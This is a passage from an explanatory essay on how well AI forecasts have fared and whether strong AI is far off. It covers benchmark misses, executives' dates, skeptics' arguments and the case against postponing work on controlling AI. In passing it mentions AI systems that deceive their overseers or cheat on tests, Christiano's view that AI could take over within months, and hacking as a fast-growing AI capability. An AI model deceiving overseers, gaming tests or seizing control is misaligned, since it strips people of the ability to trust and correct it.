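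Todd explains his other misses in a similar way. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misread benchmark scores. When ability grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise by two points and expects another two next time will predict much too small a gain.

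Some of the misses are smaller than they look. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which includes the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast, a reader points out that the test had only 15 hard problems. The model that scored 33% had solved five of them, and the experts had forecast the equivalent of about two.

Other forecasts were accurate. In a survey about 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was this close partly because some people answered late. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, OpenAI's o3 scored 24% at the end of 2024, already more than earlier respondents had expected for the end of 2025. People who answered after that gave much higher forecasts.

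### The mathematics forecast

Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize. In the 2024 survey, the expected date was later, about 2054.

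Other groups were more optimistic, but not by enough. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or help substantially, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that the panel disagreed widely, with a quarter of the experts at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy."

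As late as August 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the six remaining problems as no closer to being solved by AI than by people. OpenAI's AI solved one of them in September, and Claude and Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

A median of 2054 does allow for an early surprise. If the chance were the same every year, even odds by 2054 would mean about 2.3% a year, or 4.5% for 2025 and 2026 together. Good forecasters should see an event that unlikely about once in 22 tries, so this miss alone would not prove much.

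The wording of the question also matters. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median answer of 17 forecasters was December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count even if a journal published it.

### The persuasion tournament

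In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted events and tried to change each other's minds. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports what probability each group had given to the AI results that actually happened:

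| What happened | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four events were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and one in 500 by the experts'. But better language models raise all four scores, so the events tend to happen together. If they always did, the chance would be the lowest number in each column, which is one in 43 for the superforecasters and one in 12 for the experts. One in 43 is still a bad result for the superforecasters, but it is about 700 times as likely as one in 32,000.

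The same applies to Todd's comparison. Scores in mathematics and programming, time horizons and company revenue all rose after AI companies learned to train reasoning models, so someone who underestimated that development would have been wrong about all of them. Todd's list of misses is closer to one large surprise than to six separate ones, and a slowdown could make the next six forecasts too high.

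The forecasters in the tournament were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the simple rule either. The trend is therefore a good starting point for forecasting the next year or two, and a forecaster who departs from it should have a specific reason.

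### Executives' dates and economic effects

Leaders of AI companies have made the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, of which five had been settled by September. Four of those had failed. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei that AI would by then write 90% of code. Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

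The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, which is why Hinton's prediction counts as a failure. But that figure only measures employment, and his prediction was partly about how well AI would read scans.

Todd judges the executives less harshly. He thinks that when they promised something within six months, anyone who expected it to take six to 18 months would have done well. This is compatible with the Ledger's verdicts, because a prediction that comes true four months late fails under the Ledger's rules but is only a small error under his. The Ledger also chooses the most prominent predictions, and five is a small sample. The State of AI Report (2026) grades 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

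In early 2025, company leaders predicted AGI within two to five years. If those dates slipped in the same proportion as their shorter promises, AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2040. But nobody knows whether a correction based on promises about the next few months also applies to a goal years away that the leaders rarely defined.

Modest forecasts of AI's economic effects have mostly been right. Todd and most other forecasters expected that AI would not have had a large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. AI companies, however, have earned more revenue than expected. Hinton's mistake about radiologists is still a warning against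 using test results to predict what will happen to a profession.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind twice

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in 2025 and has since moved its forecasts both earlier and later. The scenario described the course of events the group considered most likely, in which strong AI arrived sooner than in the group's median forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group judged that the scenario had been broadly accurate in describing AI agents as useful but unreliable, but wrong about competition. The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real lead among American companies was two months at most.

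By the summer of 2026, events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had its largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But by August, the group's dates for a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher had moved to the end of 2028 or later. Within a week of METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved those dates earlier, to 2027.

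Forecasters who follow the evidence should revise their dates in both directions, because if they could tell which way their next revision would go, they should have made it already. So it would be unfair to criticize the group just for changing direction. It is more reasonable to ask whether the group moved its dates too far in November.

Its model had given a chance of less than 4% to a speed-up as large as the one it inferred from METR's report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it were not. Someone who began at 4% should then raise their probability to 40%. If METR would report a speed-up that wasn't real only 1% of the time, they should raise it to 77%. A very surprising report can therefore justify a large revision and still leave plenty of doubt, depending on how reliable METR is.

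The economist Karthik Tadepalli initially endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. Most people who expect strong AI to take a long time doubt the later step from an AI that is excellent at AI research to one that beats experts at everything. METR had no evidence about that step, so he sees no reason for those people to change their minds. This is a good objection to the group's forecast for strong AI, but a weaker one to its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

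Many other people changed their forecasts that month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Christiano's view is notable because he had argued against Yudkowsky that people could learn a lot from experiments before the first critical try. But these revisions were largely responses to the same report, so most of them are wrong if METR is wrong.

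### Why nobody has a record on strong AI

Until strong AI arrives, only forecasts that it would come early can be proved wrong. Simon and Good gave dates that have passed, so their forecasts have failed. A researcher who said in 1970 that it would take 300 years might be much further from the truth, but that forecast has not failed yet. The many failed predictions are good evidence that the founders were overconfident, but not that people who give late dates are better forecasters.

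In the persuasion tournament, people who did well on the short-term questions that have resolved held much the same range of views about long-term risks as people who did badly. So Todd's comparison is a reason to listen to him about next year's benchmarks, but a much weaker reason to trust his date for AGI.

One of the tournament's questions about strong AI, to be settled in 2030, is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts on AI 9%, though only five of those experts answered. If Bostrom affirms it, the result will favor the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought that outcome was much more likely.

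## The case that strong AI is still far off

It makes more sense to judge the skeptics by their reasons, because nobody can judge them by their record on strong AI. The median LEAP expert expects AGI around 2050, while other forecasters expect it this decade. Sarma and colleagues write that even people who have similar training, work in the same organization and look at the same data often disagree widely about dates.

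Some of the skeptics' arguments are about how soon anyone can build strong AI, and others are about how soon it will change the economy. Only a delay in building it gives researchers more time to solve the control problem, because a system can be dangerous before anyone outside the company that built it uses it.

### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to Forlini, he is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build what he calls a world model, which he thinks today's systems lack.

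Language models learn to predict text, whereas a world model would predict how an action will change a physical scene. A robot with a good world model could compare several ways of loading a dishwasher before trying any. Brown University (2026) quotes LeCun as calling the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS." In Seoul in October, he predicted that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and act in the physical world (Jo, 2026).

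LeCun supports this with a calculation, which appears in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). The largest models train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words. At three bytes each, that comes to 60–90 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

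A small child has seen about as much data as the largest language models are trained on. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

One problem with this argument is that most visual input is repetitive. A child who looks at a kitchen wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing after the first second. Children blind from birth receive none of those 115 terabytes, but they still learn to talk and reason. LeCun's conclusion is also only about text. The leading models train on images too, and on tasks that a computer can score, so AI companies could agree with him about text and still expect to succeed.

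LeCun's practical tests are harder to dismiss. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports two of them: a robot that can do a job without any training for it, and a level-5 self-driving car, which could drive anywhere a person could. LeCun points out that teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice because they already understand how objects move. AI has not passed either test. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, but only in areas it has prepared for.

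LeCun expects human-level AI sooner than his reputation suggests. In October 2024 he wrote that it would take "several years if not a decade," and added that he and Sam Altman did not really disagree about the timing. He disagrees with the AI companies mostly about how to build such a system.

### Chollet, Marcus and unfamiliar problems

The software engineer François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to pick up a new skill from very little experience, and he designed a series of tests called ARC-AGI to measure it. He argued that researchers were mistakenly measuring skill itself, which a system can gain from a huge amount of practice.

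The third version, released in March 2026, consists of short games with no instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. People could solve all of them, but the best AI models scored under 1%. In November ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% using software adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. AI took about five years to beat the first version of the test, less than two to beat the second, and about eight months to beat the third.

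Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He never claimed that passing one of these tests would prove a system generally intelligent. His standard is fair because he set it in advance and anyone can try to meet it. In 2025 he said he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, so he is a poor authority for the view that strong AI is far off, though people still cite him for it.

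Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks handle problems like those in their training and fail unpredictably on others. He wants developers to combine neural networks with older methods that follow explicit rules. In 2025 he drew attention to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple that tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions but failed at around eight to ten disks, even when the researchers gave them the method.

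The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves, ten need 1,023 and twelve need 4,095. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish the seven-disk puzzle without error in 88% of attempts, the ten-disk puzzle in 36% and the twelve-disk puzzle in under 2%. A sudden collapse can therefore come from rare slips in a long answer, so it doesn't prove that the solver can't reason. Critics of the Apple study also noted that the models could write a short program to solve the puzzle for any number of disks. Marcus can reply that his point is about reliability, and that one error in every thousand steps would be unacceptable in work such as accounting.

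Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much longer chain of exact reasoning than any of these puzzles requires, and it counts heavily against the claim that language models can't reason through something new. But Claude wrote the proof in Lean, which checks each step by fixed rules, so Marcus could also call it an example of the combination he has recommended.

In late 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, and translating written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three of them require books, screenplays or scientific discoveries worthy of a major prize, with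 little or no human help. Marcus would therefore win even if AI did the other seven, which don't require great originality.

The most widely quoted evidence for the skeptics is a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents who thought a new idea was necessary did not say how long it would take to find. After the survey, AI companies built bigger language models, but they also greatly expanded training by trial and reward, and gave models tools and longer to work. If those changes count as new approaches, the 76% may already have been proved right that scaling was not enough, but the missing pieces took months rather than decades.

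### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described another gap in 2025. A new employee becomes useful over months by noticing mistakes and learning how the office works, while a language model starts each session with only its training and whatever notes it receives. Patel compared this to a way of teaching the saxophone that would never work, in which a student plays once and is sent away, and the next student gets written notes on what went wrong.

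Most jobs depend on this kind of knowledge, and the gap helps explain why the newest models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Developers have narrowed the gap by giving models longer memories and better notes. Patel guessed in 2025 that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by about 2032. His more recent forecast of superintelligence by 2030 suggests that he no longer thinks the gap means strong AI is far off.

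### Work that nobody can score

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, a forecast based on benchmarks covers only the easily verified tasks, because a benchmark needs answers that somebody can score.

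Much of their evidence comes from an experiment that tested an AI agent on AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

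Both agents handled the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators who made forecasts beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own first ideas, tested them on tiny datasets, and given up on the best ones within ten hours. One had set aside 42 hours for exploring and stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automatic reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

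Two papers make a very small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew an AI had written them. Anthropic has also released better models since then. However, the faults were not subtle, and a second test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of them. Kirgis and colleagues also noticed that the agents' own reviewing tool found many of the faults the human experts found, and that it never recommended acceptance. If such a tool can tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train better agents. Both papers were bad, so nobody knows yet whether it can.

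### TasteVal and the choice of questions

A different test from October looks much worse for the skeptics. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent writes the code and runs it on a single chip, and the model then decides what to try next, for up to 40 hours of computing. The eight tasks include selecting training data and training small language models. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt set the standard.

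The score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' scores have doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Jaffe and Sherburn's other findings in the same study are less dramatic. When they compared the quality of the final results, regardless of how much computing was used, they found that models had doubled their performance about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much quicker at matching an expert, but their lead in the final result is growing more slowly. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run.

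When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tried lost roughly half their efficiency or more, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and none contained a component absent from the published literature. This fits LeCun's view, reported by 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, that outside mathematics and software, AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge. But the human experts invented nothing either, as 92% of their submissions followed or combined known methods and 8% modified one.

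TasteVal gives every participant the same problem, so it doesn't measure whether AI can choose a problem worth solving. Three other studies come closer to that:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. The researchers' own agreement with those choices was about 77%, and guessing would give 50%, so the model was a little over a third of the way from guessing to human level.
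- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest ones designed better studies than his published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.
- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, asked six models for research proposals based on the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what people published in 2026. The models found the same broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. This way of scoring penalizes a good idea that no person happened to have.

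A research proposal can also look better than it is. According to the review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), judges in earlier experiments rated a language model's ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas. After experts carried out both sets, that advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished projects based on the researchers' ideas.

Together these results support the idea of a chasm, though designing experiments was on the far side of it a year ago and no longer is. AI is still weak at deciding what to work on and when to start again, but this may hold back AI research less than it seems to. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known score. By METR's estimate, Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace with people still choosing the direction.

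### "Normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known essay, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls AI a normal technology, as they say electricity and the internet are. They meant that people would absorb AI as they have absorbed other tools, and that it should not be treated as a separate species. Because of the word "normal", people often count them among those who think AI is overrated, and they soon had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that it "doesn't mean mundane or predictable." In November 2026 they and Bommasani called advanced AI transformative, which was a change of emphasis more than of opinion.

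Kapoor and colleagues' main claim is that organizations, laws and habits limit how fast AI changes society more than AI's abilities do. In medicine, one of their examples, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. If a new drug took four years to discover and six to test, an AI that made discovery instant would only cut the total from ten years to six. Kapoor and colleagues also want to know whether people could safely speed up trials, and they criticize those who defend existing institutions just to keep things as they are.

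The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that the dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything people can do. If it can, it could also manage other AI systems and do the work of reorganizing a company. He suggests paying people to record themselves doing a job and training the next model on the recordings. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks some tasks will always be left for people, but it is less convincing about speed. A hospital that could replace its front-desk staff with AI tomorrow would still have to deal with contracts, regulators and patients, and a patient can't finish a two-year drug trial in a week.

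In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but says he is not losing sleep over it. He also observes that AI has changed software and AI research before other professions. Faster adoption in those two fields would do the most to bring strong AI closer, and managers there don't need a regulator's permission to use a new model.

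The normal-technology view is mainly a reason to expect slow change in jobs and economic growth. Someone could accept all of it and still expect a company to have superhuman systems in its data centers by 2030.

### Electricity, chips and money

A shortage of computing power would delay the development of strong AI. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025. The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to limit growth, and it doubts that companies will complete every project they have announced.

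Money may run short before electricity does. The four big technology companies' capital spending was about $400 billion in 2025. If it doubled every year, it would reach $12.8 trillion in 2030, about two fifths of the current US economy. Spending can't keep growing at that rate for long, even if investors are confident in AI, and in the autumn of 2026 they became less confident. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November. According to Reuters, investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and political opposition to data centers.

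If spending grows more slowly, strong AI could take much longer to arrive. In the earlier example, strong AI was 6.6 years away if training runs quadrupled in size every year. If they only doubled, it would be 13.3 years away.

Several facts suggest a shorter delay than this. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the supply of power, chips and data would still allow a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, if someone paid for it. Companies can also get more from the same chips by using better methods, as Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests. A crash also doesn't destroy what companies have already built. The Nasdaq index fell by 78% between 2000 and 2002, but the fiber-optic cables remained and internet use kept growing. The fall in 2026 has been much smaller so far, and AI companies have far more revenue than most internet companies had then.

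But researchers need chips to test new methods, so a long slump would slow them down too. A shortage would most likely widen the range of possible arrival dates for strong AI. If strong AI is only a few more years of growth away, it may arrive before spending levels off. Otherwise, each later year would add less computing than recent years have, and the wait could be decades longer.

### Impossible in principle

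A few thinkers argue that strong AI will never arrive. The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 based their case on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel proved that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules can't prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and therefore that the human mind does something no rule-following machine can do.

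The usual reply is that Gödel's statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and for complicated rules nobody can simply see that they are. The mathematician knows only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and a machine can prove that too. Penrose also suggested that the brain uses quantum effects that no computer can reproduce. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such effects in the brain would vanish in less than a trillionth of a second, far too quickly to affect a nerve cell.

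In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues used computational complexity theory to offer a proof that no practical method can learn to behave like a person from examples of human behavior. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. Learning every possible pattern of behavior would be impossible, but human behavior is one highly structured pattern. Searle's Chinese room argument is no obstacle either, because it concerns whether a machine understands, not what it can do.

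The general answer to such arguments is that the brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, is a physical system with general intelligence, so physics must allow such systems. Even if Penrose were right about quantum effects, engineers could in principle build a machine that used them. But this reply shows only that strong AI is possible, not that it is close. The sun shows that fusion is possible, yet engineers have tried for seventy years to build a fusion power plant without success.

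### What would change a skeptic's mind

Each argument predicts that something will not happen soon, so each of them can fail.

| Argument | What it would delay | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Language models lack a model of the physical world | Capability, mostly in physical work | A robot that does unfamiliar household jobs without training |
| AI can't adapt to unfamiliar problems | Capability | Nobody can design a test that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI |
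| AI can't do work that nobody can score | Capability | Researchers accept papers that agents write on their unpublished questions |
| Chips, electricity or money will run short | Capability | AI keeps improving at the same rate after spending levels off |
| Organizations and laws change slowly | Effects only | Productivity jumps across many industries within a year or two of a new model |
| Strong AI is impossible | Capability, permanently | A system that can do every task better and more cheaply than people |

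Skeptics who expect strong AI to arrive late need only one of the arguments about capability to be right. If each of the four arguments, leaving out impossibility, had an independent 25% chance of describing an obstacle that will delay strong AI past 2040, the chance that at least one does would be 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. A person can therefore think each argument is probably wrong and still reasonably expect strong AI to arrive after 2040. The chance would be lower if the arguments tend to fail together, as they might if one new method solved several problems at once.

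The same calculation is less reassuring about control, because a system can be dangerous without having every human ability. Breaking into computers doesn't require robot hands, and an intruder knows at once whether an attack has worked, so hacking is among the tasks at which AI improves fastest. Only two of the four arguments therefore apply to hacking, and the chance of a delay falls to 44%.

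## Whether distance makes the problem safe to leave

Suppose the skeptics are right about dates and strong AI is decades away. That alone doesn't make it sensible to leave the control problem until later. The full argument from distance goes like this:

1. Strong AI is far off.
2. People can do little useful work on controlling it until it is near.
3. They will get clear warning when it is near.
4. So attention to the control problem now is wasted.

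Forecasts bear only on premise 1. Someone could correctly predict when strong AI will arrive and still be wrong about whether early research is useful and whether people would notice a warning.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known argument that the problem is too distant to work on now comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared trying to stop AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars. In hundreds of years people may have colonized Mars, and pollution there may be killing them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away.

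Ng expected a long wait for human-level AI because he thought it would need very different algorithms. He pointed out that translation programs had been trained on practically every text that existed in both English and Chinese, yet still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. Programs now translate much better, though they are still trained on far more text than any person reads. When the interviewer asked whether human-level AI might arrive in 40 years, Ng did not give a date.

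His position was milder than the slogan suggests. He told Fortune (2016) that he didn't object to other people starting committees, as long as he didn't have to join one. A year later, in Stanford GSB (2017), he complained that hype about evil AI was hiding the more serious problem of job losses. This is a reasonable way for one engineer to choose what to work on, but weaker advice for a whole field, which can study job losses and still spare a few hundred people for the control problem.

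Skeptics and believers in AI risk used to disagree little about what to do. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* repeats a joke from the end of Russell's survey of the debate, in which both sides want a couple of bright people to start on the preliminaries, without panic or bans, and differ only in which part they emphasize. The two sides are further apart now that some believers want laws to slow AI development.

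### An asteroid due in 2069

Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, countered Ng's comparison by arguing that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. The right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives, so a danger 50 years away is already urgent if solving it takes 60 years. Nobody can say in advance how long a solution will take.

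Russell also thinks the Mars comparison is misleading because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies are putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. He suggests comparing AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars that doesn't consider what anyone would breathe.

Starting early also makes an asteroid easier to deflect. To miss Earth, it has to end up roughly 6,400 kilometers, or one Earth radius, off its course. If we ignore the curve of its orbit, a push fifty years ahead would have to change its speed by about 4 millimeters per second, compared with about 20 centimeters per second one year ahead. Premise 2 claims the opposite about AI, that early effort achieves less than the same effort later. The asteroid example doesn't refute that, because engineers already understand how asteroids move, and nobody has an equally good theory of AI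 systems that don't exist yet.

A danger can be real even if it is distant. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked leading colleagues when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% answered that it would take more than 25 years. Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the survey had never asked about threats, and that the same reasoning would let people ignore climate change. Russell had himself answered that superintelligence was more than 25 years away.

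### Early work and late warnings

Premise 2 had some merit when Ng spoke in 2015. Researchers then worried about how a machine could understand human values, and language models later solved much of that problem. But some early work stayed useful. In 2017, Christiano and others published a method for training AI on human judgments, and five years later ChatGPT's developers used a version of it to make a language model follow instructions.

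Whatever its merits then, the premise is hard to defend now that researchers can study real systems that deceive their overseers or cheat on tests, instead of having to imagine them. The results may not carry over to much more capable systems, but doubt about how far the work will get doesn't justify waiting to start it.

Premise 3 depends on people recognizing a warning and agreeing about what it means. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagreed at the time about how significant each one was. METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic might be such a warning, but forecasters disagree about whether it should change a skeptic's mind.

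Anyone who relies on a future warning should therefore be able to describe it beforehand. Otherwise, they can decide after each new result that it didn't require strong AI after all.

### Rutherford and Szilard

On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had led the research that revealed the atom's structure, told a meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting useful energy from atoms were "moonshine." In his native New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported his speech under the words "A theory exploded."

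Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. He later recalled that he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. Neutrons, which physicists had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus doesn't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a single reaction could set off two more, which could set off four, and so on. The American Nuclear Society's article *Anniversary* dates Szilard's idea to September 12, the day after the speech.

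Dafoe and Russell use the story to argue that people should not assume that a technology will never arrive. They write that it is "better to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it." Russell made the same point in 2019, writing that "we cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity." He was criticizing a report by AI researchers that called superhuman robots probably impossible, and he compared the researchers to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

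Szilard had the idea within 24 hours, but he did not know which element would work. He suspected beryllium, partly because physicists had published a wrong value for the mass of helium. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied on particles that nobody had observed, and a sensible physicist could have dismissed it. The missing piece was nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938. A chain reaction first ran on December 2, 1942, nine years after Szilard's walk. Whether Rutherford was mistaken depends on which record of his words one trusts. He was right if, as one record has it, he was talking only about the means and knowledge available at the time, but wrong if, as another has it, he doubted that people would ever control atomic energy well enough to make money from it.

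Nine years is still very short for something that a leading authority had called moonshine. But this is one case, and people retell it because the expert was wrong so quickly. Estimating how often this happens would require a list of inventions that experts had confidently called distant, including those that stayed distant. Several of these would come from AI, where the people who doubted Herbert Simon in 1965 were right for decades. The story is good evidence that an expert who can't see a route to an invention may have missed it, but it is little help in estimating how likely anyone is to find a route to strong AI in the next ten years.

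### Trusting ingenuity with one job and not the other

Many people who feel reassured about AI believe both that strong AI is far off and that people will learn to control it. These beliefs are consistent if building strong AI and controlling it differ enough as tasks, though Russell's remark suggests that people who hold both trust human ingenuity only when it suits them. Engineers finished the Y2K repairs on time but have not finished fusion power in seventy years, so it was reasonable to trust them with the repairs while doubting them on fusion.

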